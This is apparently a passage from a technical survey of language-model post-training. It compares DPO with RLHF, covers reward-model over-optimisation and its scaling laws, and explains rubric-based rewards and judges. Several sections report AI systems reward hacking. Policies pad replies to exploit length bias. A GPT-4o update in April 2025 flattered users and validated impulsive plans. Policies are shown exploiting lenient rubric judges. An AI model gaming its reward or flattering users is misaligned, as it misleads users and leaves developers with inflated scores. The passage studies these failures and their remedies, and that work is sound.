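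Limited data can again favour RLHF. In the construction that Shi and colleagues analyse, if people's choices depend on only 10 of a reply's 1,000 features, DPO's error shrinks no faster than 1,000/n for n comparisons. The error of a reward model trained to rely on only a few features can shrink to about 10 × ln 1,000 / n, or 69/n, ignoring constants.

How recently the model wrote the replies it trains on seems to matter more than the choice of loss. In an early comparison on identical data, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), PPO scored 1.3 points higher than DPO on reasoning, 2.9 higher on coding and 2.3 higher on safety, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. However, PPO also writes new replies throughout training, which standard DPO does not. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two factors by training an 8-billion-parameter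 Llama model on real users' requests and varying how often the current policy wrote new replies. A reward model scored the replies, and DPO trained on the best and worst of each group. GPT-4 models judged the results on two public tests.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| DPO, all replies written in advance | 53.2% | 38.2 |
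| DPO, writer refreshed every 10 updates | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| DPO, writer refreshed every 5 updates | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| DPO, writer refreshed every update | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 |

DPO with up-to-date replies beat DPO with old ones by a wide margin, but DPO and GRPO each won one of the tests. These results come from a single small model, and the ranking can change with the starting model. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026), a fine-tuned Qwen model reached an 82.0% win rate against the developer's own chat model with DPO and 73.8% when trained directly on a reward. Gemma reached 54.2% with DPO and 75.9% when trained directly on a reward.

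DPO on existing comparisons is a sensible first choice for a team with a fixed dataset and little computing power. A team that can generate replies during training should probably do so, with either loss. It will need something to score those replies, which makes DPO less simple. A separately trained preference model is a better choice for this than the policy's own implied rewards, because *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that it judged newly generated replies more accurately.

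Whichever loss they choose, builders should not train on preferences alone. In an experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, chat-only training lowered the model's accuracy on a maths test from 47.4% to 35.0%. Mixing in maths problems with a verifier raised it to 57.3% and slightly improved the chat scores too.

### How quality falls while the score rises

Optimising a policy hard against a reward model can make its replies worse even as their scores improve. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. Measuring it properly would require people to judge replies at many stages of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of people. They had this "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, score 100,000 pairs of replies, and labelled the higher-scoring reply in each pair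 as preferred. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores, which they never used as a reward.

They optimised using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n doesn't change the policy's weights, but the selected replies differ from its ordinary replies by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 for the best of 4 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

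With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten replies, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among a hundred, an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. The pattern is much clearer in averages than on single questions. For example, among 30,000 replies to the same riddle, the answer with the highest proxy score was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55.

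Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, using d for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors come to outweigh that benefit. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. The team chose the best-of-n formula from results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

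### Where the peak falls

Once a builder has estimated a and b, they can calculate the stopping point. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b). For illustration, suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25. The peak is then at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 replies. The gold score there is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, measured in standard deviations above the starting policy's average. Choosing from 22,000 replies takes more computing, but it raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

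For reinforcement learning, the slope of the gold score is a − b ln d − b, so the score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d ≈ 2.72, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 and the gold score is 1.36. The score falls back to zero at a KL divergence of about 55. Lowering b to 0.4 moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 20 and raises the peak score to 1.79, so modest improvements in the reward model can make much more optimisation worthwhile. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, larger reward models had a smaller b and about the same a.

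Reinforcement learning reached the same gold score as best-of-n, but at a far higher KL divergence, so a KL stopping point found with one method can't be applied to the other.

Gao and colleagues suggest that two kinds of error shape these curves. The first is random error, which makes some replies score higher than they deserve. If it makes up a quarter of the variance in proxy scores, about a quarter of any rise in the score is illusory, but under ordinary assumptions true quality still rises. They think true quality falls mostly because of the second kind, which occurs when the policy starts writing replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. A rule that worked within that data, such as "longer answers are better", may fail outside it.

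The team also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but going over the same data four times didn't. A policy five times larger gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Raising the KL penalty β made the run settle sooner, much like stopping early, but didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. The team warned that this last finding may depend on their training settings.

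The gold model is a limitation of the design. It belongs to the same family of models as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. It also can't reveal cases where people's choices differ from what they want.

### What later work adds

The same problem occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, reports that the decline can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

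*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) explains how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M, a question Gao and colleagues had left open. The theory treats training as choosing the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of ln N, and M comparisons provide information about at most 2M replies. The highest achievable gain should therefore grow roughly as the square root of ln M, and the KL divergence at that peak roughly as ln M. If the gain followed this rule exactly, going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 25%.

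Aouad and colleagues' experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, compared with 0.571 for a straight line. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is much stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted sampled replies rather than training a policy, and no people took part.

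The rise and fall is not inevitable either. If a proxy's only error is adding the same constant to every score, it ranks replies perfectly and no amount of selection will do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example and cites an analysis in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether optimisation favours the replies the proxy gets wrong.

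### Length

A reward model's error is sometimes easy to identify. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A more common error is to reward length itself. People often have good reason to choose a longer reply, because it tends to contain more information. If the comparisons rarely include long, padded replies, the reward model has little evidence to distinguish length from information, and the policy can raise its score by adding words without adding information. Gao and colleagues saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

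The closed-form solution shows how a small bias in the reward model becomes a large one in the policy. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the reward model scores the longer one 0.1 higher. It then predicts that people would prefer the longer reply 52.5% of the time, an error that would hardly show up in an accuracy test. With β = 0.05, however, the best policy multiplies the odds of the longer reply by exp(0.1/0.05), or about 7.4. If the two replies were equally likely before training, the policy now produces the longer one 88% of the time.

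Lanchantin and colleagues saw replies grow in this way during their chat training, and attribute it to the policy exploiting the length bias of a ready-made reward model. They list three remedies: using a reward model with less length bias, adding a length penalty to the loss, and dividing the reward by length when choosing which version of the policy to keep. They used the last because it was the simplest. In some of their maths runs, however, replies became much shorter and accuracy fell, so a length penalty would have been the wrong fix.

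*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO is particularly prone to length bias and to overfitting noisy labels. The 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms found that smaller models, and models allowed less KL divergence, relied more heavily on length. Adding a length correction to the objective changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. The correction addresses only length, so the model can still exploit other errors in the proxy.

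### Sycophancy

A sycophantic chatbot tells people what they want to hear. Suppose a user plans to get out of a friend's wedding by inventing an illness and asks the chatbot what it thinks. Praising the plan may please the user more than pointing out how easily the friend could find out. If the user presses the thumbs-up button, the reward records that the reply pleased them but can't record whether the advice was good.

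Sharma, Tong and colleagues traced this fault to the training data in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing human comparisons, people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a persuasive sycophantic reply over a correct one. More labels of the same kind would not remove this error, because the reward model is predicting people's choices correctly.

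### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Such a fault passed all of OpenAI's formal checks in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT every week at the time.

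OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weights on these signals shape the result. The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the effects worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so in general.

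OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good before the release. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, and some of them reported that this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy specifically, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI required before a release measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

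The trial could not independently check the update, because both relied on the same kind of feedback. The update had been trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial's measures included these ratings along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A version that won approval by flattering people would do well in both training and the trial.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised training and system prompts that steer the model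 away from sycophancy, more testing by users before release, and a choice of personalities.

The second account, on 2 May, focused on how OpenAI decides to release a model. The company said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trials looked good. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model before its release. It would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

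OpenAI wrote these accounts within days of the event, and they don't separate the effect of the new reward from the effects of the other changes. They also include no sycophancy scores for the withdrawn version or its replacement, so they can't show how much the promised changes would help. Rewarding long-term satisfaction would address part of the cause, but that reward is delayed and still a proxy, because people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

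### Checks during training

The most direct safeguard is to keep collecting human comparisons of the policy's current replies and use them to update the reward model, much as the Hopper experiment kept collecting comparisons while its policy improved. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example above, three rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 2.85. The formula assumes each new reward model is as good for its round as the first was, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later simulated the process with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the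 original policy was most robust, though it gave the policy less room to improve.

Developers should keep some fresh comparisons out of training and use them to test the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends held-out human judgements together with adversarial prompts and safety tests, because a high reward-model score is not enough. With 400 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so a smaller decline could easily go unnoticed. The GPT-4o case suggests that developers should also record testers' written objections and ask some judges whether the advice is sound, separately from whether they like it.

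These held-out judgements also show when to stop. The builder saves the policy at regular intervals, plots the independent score against the KL divergence, and keeps the version with the highest score. The training reward can't be used to find this peak because it usually keeps rising. The same happens with other proxies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a run on medical questions that used written criteria as the reward. An independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. A pilot run with a smaller policy may show roughly where the peak will be, since Gao and colleagues' two policies peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, but two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

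Another safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores in an ensemble. Taking the average, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, makes the policy less sensitive to one model's peculiar errors. A more cautious option is to use the lowest score. Suppose three reward models give an effusive wedding reply 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3, and a warm one 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1. The effusive reply has the higher average, 1.4 to 1.2, but the warm one has the higher minimum, 1.1 to 0.3. The models' disagreement is also a useful warning, and this pair would be a good one for people to compare.

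*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) supports the method in simulations with a gold model. Another 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. If every member learned from comparisons in which longer or more flattering replies won, they will all overrate such replies, and neither the average nor the lowest score will reveal the error.

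Length therefore needs its own check. If a new policy wins 60% of all comparisons but only 50% of those between replies of similar length, most of its apparent improvement may come from writing longer replies. Lanchantin and colleagues evaluated their models on a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length. The models' replies grew longer during training, but their win rates stayed far above the starting model's after the adjustment, so length alone is unlikely to explain the gain. The adjustment doesn't correct for flattery or invented facts in replies of the same length.

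## Scoring open-ended answers with rubrics and judges

A reward model gives a whole reply one number. If medical advice scores 1.2, the developer can't tell whether the score reflects the right dose, the sympathetic tone or the length. A rubric replaces the broad question "is this good medical advice?" with a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and a judge marks the reply against them.

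In an example from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq. The rubric's seven criteria include applying the formula, recommending about 150 mEq, and explaining why the first dose should correct only part of the problem. A judge with little medical knowledge can mark most of these because they contain the facts.

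Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), a forerunner of rubric-based scoring, trains a chatbot on feedback from a language model that follows one fixed set of written principles. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues object in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) that this approach assumes one set of criteria can cover everything that matters. A principle about avoiding harm applies to every prompt but doesn't specify the right dose for a particular patient.

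### From a prompt to a reward

The usual procedure has six steps.

1. The builder collects prompts like those the chatbot will receive, and drops or rewrites any that are too vague to support definite criteria.
2. An expert or a language model writes the criteria for each prompt, preferably with a reference answer or sample replies at hand.
3. The same writer gives each criterion a weight.
4. The policy writes several replies, and the judge marks each one on each criterion, usually as met or not met.
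5. A formula combines the marks into one reward.
6. GRPO or a similar algorithm updates the policy, which then writes new replies.

The wording of the criteria determines how much the judge has to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a rubric method developed mainly at Amazon, contrasts two criteria for a question about ice. One requires the reply to explain that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding, which the judge only has to look for. The other requires a "scientifically accurate explanation", so the judge has to know the chemistry. Four judges agreed with a reference judge more often on specific criteria like the first. Their average kappa was 0.72, compared with 0.61 on the vaguer type, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, though the vaguer type had only 59 examples.

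### The reward formula

With met-or-not marks, the standard formula is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Dividing by the total weight keeps every reward between 0 and 1, however many criteria a prompt has.

Suppose the rubric for the wedding reply gives a weight of 5 to declining clearly, 3 to thanking the friend, and 2 to suggesting another way to celebrate. It also has a penalty criterion, with a weight of 2, for inventing an excuse. Gunjal and colleagues phrase penalties positively, so the criterion would be "avoids inventing an excuse", and a reply that meets it earns the 2 points. A reply that declines clearly, suggests a dinner and invents nothing, but doesn't thank the friend, scores (5 + 2 + 2)/12 = 0.75. If it also invents an excuse, it scores 7/12, or 0.58.

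*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric scoring, gives penalties negative weights and divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone. The same two replies then score 7/10 = 0.70 and (7 − 2)/10 = 0.50. GRPO usually computes the same advantages either way, because the two sets of scores differ only by a scale factor and a constant. The exception is very bad replies, because Autorubric raises negative totals to zero. A reply that meets none of the positive criteria therefore scores zero whether or not it invents an excuse. Under the positive phrasing, it would still score 2/12 for avoiding the excuse.

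Mixing the two conventions is more dangerous, since a positive weight on a criterion that describes a fault rewards the fault. Gunjal and colleagues' published examples mix the wording. One penalty criterion describes a fault ("Does not mention the risks…") and another describes avoiding one ("must not incorrectly assume…"), yet both have a weight of −1. For training, the team used positive weights and says it used positive wording too.

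A builder also has to decide how to handle a criterion the judge can't assess. Autorubric can skip it or count it as zero, among other options. If the judge can't tell whether the 0.75 reply thanks the friend, skipping that criterion removes its weight from the denominator and raises the score to 9/9, or 1. Counting it as zero leaves the score at 0.75.

A weighted sum also lets minor virtues make up for a serious error. Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and penalties 0.9, and the weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. A reply that applies the formula, uses the patient's values and recommends the full 780 mEq without a warning scores 1.7 out of 5.3, a reward of 0.32. A reply that recommends 150 mEq and explains nothing scores 1.9, a reward of 0.36, if the judge counts the penalty as avoided. The rewards are almost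 equal although one dose is five times the other. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, a reply that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but the sum doesn't enforce that. A builder could enforce it by setting the reward to zero whenever a reply fails a safety-critical criterion. But if every sampled reply fails, all the rewards are zero and GRPO has nothing to learn from.

### The Rubrics as Rewards experiments

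Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, built two sets of about 20,000 prompts each, one in medicine and one in science. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science ones, working from reference answers and averaging 7.5 criteria per prompt. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It wrote 16 replies to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

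The team tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge marks each criterion separately and a program applies the formula. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the reply and the whole rubric, then gives one score from 1 to 10. For comparison, the team trained other policies on a judge's score without a rubric, a judge's score against the reference answer, and the same four generic criteria for every prompt.

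Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. It beat the judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Both gains are relative, so a 31% gain would raise a score of 20 to about 26. The generic criteria did worse, and the team's explanation is that they missed what each prompt required. Explicit aggregation records which criteria a reply met, so a builder who needs to diagnose the reward may prefer it.

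GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench replies, so part of the 31% gain may reflect its preferences. The gain was smaller on a multiple-choice test, where a judge's preferences matter much less.

A further experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
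|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning the reference into a rubric added another 4.2. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats the judge with a reference, but its lead is only 0.3 points, too small to mean much on 1,000 prompts.

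Covering enough criteria mattered more than weighting them. In a related test, full rubrics scored 37.2%, while rubrics with only the essential criteria scored 34.9%. Removing the importance labels from the full rubrics raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the penalty criteria left it at 37.2%. The team suggests that models are poor at predicting which mistakes to penalize.

Rubrics may also make small judges more effective, though the benefit isn't consistent. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy trained with rubrics scored 26.7%, compared with 22.0% without them. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the scores were 25.0% with rubrics and 24.9% without.

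### Checklists for everyday requests

Viswanathan and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary chatbot requests, which have no reference answers. They took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Four small models of different sizes answered each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter model then read the answers, listed the ways a reply could fail, and turned them into a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions. These checklists trained a better policy than checklists made from the instruction alone, which risk just repeating the instruction. On FollowBench, which tests whether a model can follow several constraints at once, the first policy met every constraint 75.3% of the time and the second 72.8%.

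The policy wrote two replies to each instruction, and the large model scored each reply from 0 to 100 on every question. Single scores varied, so the team averaged 25 of them. For a question such as whether the text contains a certain word, the large model also wrote a small program, and the team averaged the program's result with the model's score. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question and trained on them with DPO. They also added a criterion for every instruction that required a direct answer in a suitable tone, because early policies sometimes described a reply instead of writing it.

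| Source of the preferences | FollowBench | InFoBench | IFEval | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 77.3 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 75.2 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 76.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 78.6 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether a reply obeys explicit constraints, and the other two measure general quality. The checklist was the only source of preferences that improved all five scores. Without it, the same judge made the policy slightly worse on every test, so the larger model's preferences alone don't explain the gains. But the Skywork reward model beat the checklist on both general tests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title overstates the result. A checklist suits requests with many stated requirements,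 but a reward model may capture qualities the checklist omits when quality is mostly a matter of taste.

Grading with 25 scores per question took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end processors, compared with 40 hours for five scores. Five were enough on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

A training run can also use both rubrics and verifiers. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either alone.

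### Expert and generated rubrics

In the HealthBench experiment, a policy trained on generated rubrics did about as well as one trained on physicians' rubrics (35.9% and 34.8%), even though the test also used physicians' rubrics, which should have favoured the second policy. The generator had seen a reference answer, however. Without one, rubrics from the best of six generators led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics from the others to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%. In this experiment, a model could replace the expert who writes the criteria, but it did better when given a reference answer.

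Generated rubrics also inherit errors in the prompt. One published science prompt asks how "immulcifiers" (apparently a mistake for "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The generated rubric requires the reply to explain what immulcifiers do, with a weight of 4, so a reply that questions the word could lose marks.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, improve generated rubrics in three stages. A model first writes criteria while looking at a sample reply, which keeps them relevant. Several other models do the same, and their lists are merged and duplicates removed. A model then compares two excellent replies and adds harder criteria that capture what makes a reply exceptional, so that good replies don't all get the same score. Even a strong model with 235 billion parameters averaged only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics. The collection covers about 110,000 prompts, with more than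 30 criteria per prompt in medicine and writing.

To test the rubrics alone, Li and colleagues kept the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced the criteria. The HealthBench score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 47.7 with the old criteria to 62.1 with the new ones. Language models wrote both sets, so the result shows that how the criteria are generated matters, but not whether models write better criteria than physicians. The team's full recipe reached 69.3, compared with a published 67.2 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. This comparison somewhat favours the smaller model, because the team ran a separate round of reinforcement learning for each field and this version had specialised in medicine.

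### Vague questions and false precision

Even a good rubric writer can fail if the prompt is unsuitable. A request such as "explain machine learning" has so many acceptable answers that the criteria either exclude most of them or become too vague to apply consistently. Zhang and colleagues tried narrowing such prompts and found that a model asked to do this often adds a reference to a document that doesn't exist or wasn't supplied.

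One of their prompts asked what testosterone level is safe in men. A simple rewrite asked for the upper limit of the normal range according to a named 2018 guideline, and the rubric required an exact figure explicitly attributed to that guideline. All four sampled replies failed all six criteria, so there were no score differences to learn from. In other cases the rewriter referred to a glossary or a complaint email that the prompt didn't include, so the criteria tested whether the policy refused to answer.

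QUBRIC avoids this by first extracting key points from the answers of several strong models. It then builds a scenario around one or two of these points and includes the information needed to reason about it. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor sees a reading of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter. Ten of the thirteen criteria now distinguished between the four replies. For example, only two replies ruled out natural causes, as one criterion required.

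The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,000 such prompts, and its score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts rose from 71.0 to 76.5. Training with rubrics on the unrewritten prompts instead lowered the score to 68.6, and scenarios built without key points gave 73.6. To select prompts of suitable difficulty, QUBRIC keeps only those that the starting policy passes 20–50% of the time. Without this filter, the score was 69.7. Strict instruction-following got slightly worse, with the IFEval score falling from 84.0 to 82.3.

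The rewriting rules require each new prompt to have only one valid core answer. That makes a medical case easier to mark, but it would remove much of the difficulty of the wedding reply, which could have several quite different right answers. The model's creative-writing score still rose from 51.6 to 58.9, so practice on narrow scenarios may also help with open requests.

### Fixed and evolving rubrics

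A rubric written before training can go out of date. Once every reply thanks the friend, that criterion no longer provides a training signal, and the policy may have developed a fault that the rubric doesn't cover. Online Rubrics Elicitation (2025) and DR Tulu (2025), which trains models to write research reports, therefore create new criteria during training from the policy's recent replies.

QUBRIC keeps its rubrics fixed, but one of its tests supports the reasoning for updating them during training. Its rubric writer compares a strong model's reply with the starting policy's and writes criteria for what the policy's reply lacks. When the writer was given only the strong reply, the Arena-Hard score fell by 5.4 points. Criteria aimed at the policy's current weaknesses are evidently more useful, and those weaknesses change as the policy learns.

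There is less direct evidence for updating rubrics. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores for a policy trained with Online Rubrics Elicitation. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval was 55.0%, compared with 33.5% for the model it started from, but after adjustment for length the policy's rate was 30.4% and the starting model's was 36.2%. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be due to longer replies, although the figures come from different papers. For DR Tulu, Li and colleagues report 74.3 on ResearchQA, a test of answers to research questions, compared with 83.5 for a smaller model trained on their fixed rubrics. Their training questions came partly from ResearchQA, so this comparison is also inconclusive.

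Updating the rubric also makes progress harder to measure, because a reward of 0.8 on this week's criteria may mean a worse reply than 0.7 on last week's. A builder who updates the rubric needs a second, fixed rubric, kept out of training, to compare versions of the policy.

### Marking one reply or comparing two

The rubrics so far score each reply on its own, which is called pointwise judging. This gives GRPO a number directly, but a judge that scores on a scale tends to give many replies the same score. Splitting the scale into met-or-not criteria reduces these ties. In pairwise judging, the judge picks which of two replies better satisfies the rubric, so it can detect differences too small to change any single mark. However, many judges favour a reply because of its position in the pair.

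Comparing every pair of sixteen replies takes 240 judgements if the judge reads each of the 120 pairs in both orders. Xu and colleagues reduce this to 32 by having the policy write one additional reply, choosing its most probable token at each step, and comparing the sampled replies only with that one. A reply scores 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if the verdict changes with the order, and 0 if it loses in both. Pointwise judging of the same sixteen replies, with a separate call for each criterion and an average of 7.5 criteria, would take about 120 shorter judgements. Comparing replies only with the additional one makes the reward coarse, because all replies that beat it in both orders score the same.

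None of these papers compares pointwise and pairwise judging with everything else held equal. Pointwise judging is the natural choice when the criteria are factual and the builder wants to see which ones a reply missed. Pairwise judging makes more sense for style, because it is easier to decide which of two replies is warmer than whether one reply is warm enough.

### Training the rubric writer and the judge together

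Most of these methods use ready-made models to write and apply the rubrics. For Rubric-ARM, Xu and colleagues train both models, using pairs of replies in which the preferred one is labelled. The rubric writer and the judge are separate copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which first learn the format from examples. The team then fixes the writer and rewards the judge for picking the preferred reply. Next, it fixes the judge and rewards the writer when its rubric leads the judge to pick that reply. The two phases alternate because changing both models at once would give each an unstable target.

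Rubric-ARM picked the preferred reply 74.8% of the time on average across several tests. An earlier system that trained its rubric writer and judge separately scored 70.1%, and the untrained Qwen model scored 58.9%. Training Rubric-ARM's writer before its judge in each cycle lowered the result to 72.4%, probably because a weak judge gives the writer misleading feedback.

The rubrics also separate hard rules from general principles, and the judge applies the rules first. One prompt discussed the suffering that wars cause and then asked whether a thumb war is violent. A competing judge chose a reply about armed conflict, while Rubric-ARM rejected it for breaking the rule that a reply must address thumb wars. Checking hard rules first would also help with the bicarbonate rubric, where the weighted sum gave an overdose almost as high a score as the right dose.

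Policies trained with DPO on Rubric-ARM's choices also did better, averaging 51.7 across Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, compared with 47.9 for the Skywork reward model and 44.1 for checklists. But the rubric writer is rewarded for predicting preferences, so it can learn whatever criteria predict them best. If the labels favour flattering replies, a criterion about being supportive may raise its accuracy. The builder can at least read and remove that criterion, which isn't possible with a preference encoded in a reward model's weights.

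## How models exploit rubric rewards, and how to detect it

A policy can exploit a rubric reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, or it may mark every criterion correctly while the reply gets worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems on medical and science questions.

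### One judge for training, three for checking

The Scale AI team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with rubrics from RubricHub. In each run, a single judge supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same replies against the same rubrics, but the team didn't use the panel's scores in training. Both scores use the same formula, so any gap between them comes from the judging.

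Before training, the team compared possible judges with the panel's majority vote. The table gives each judge's errors as a percentage of all the criteria it marked.

| Judge | Medicine, wrongly credited | Medicine, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly credited | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
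| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

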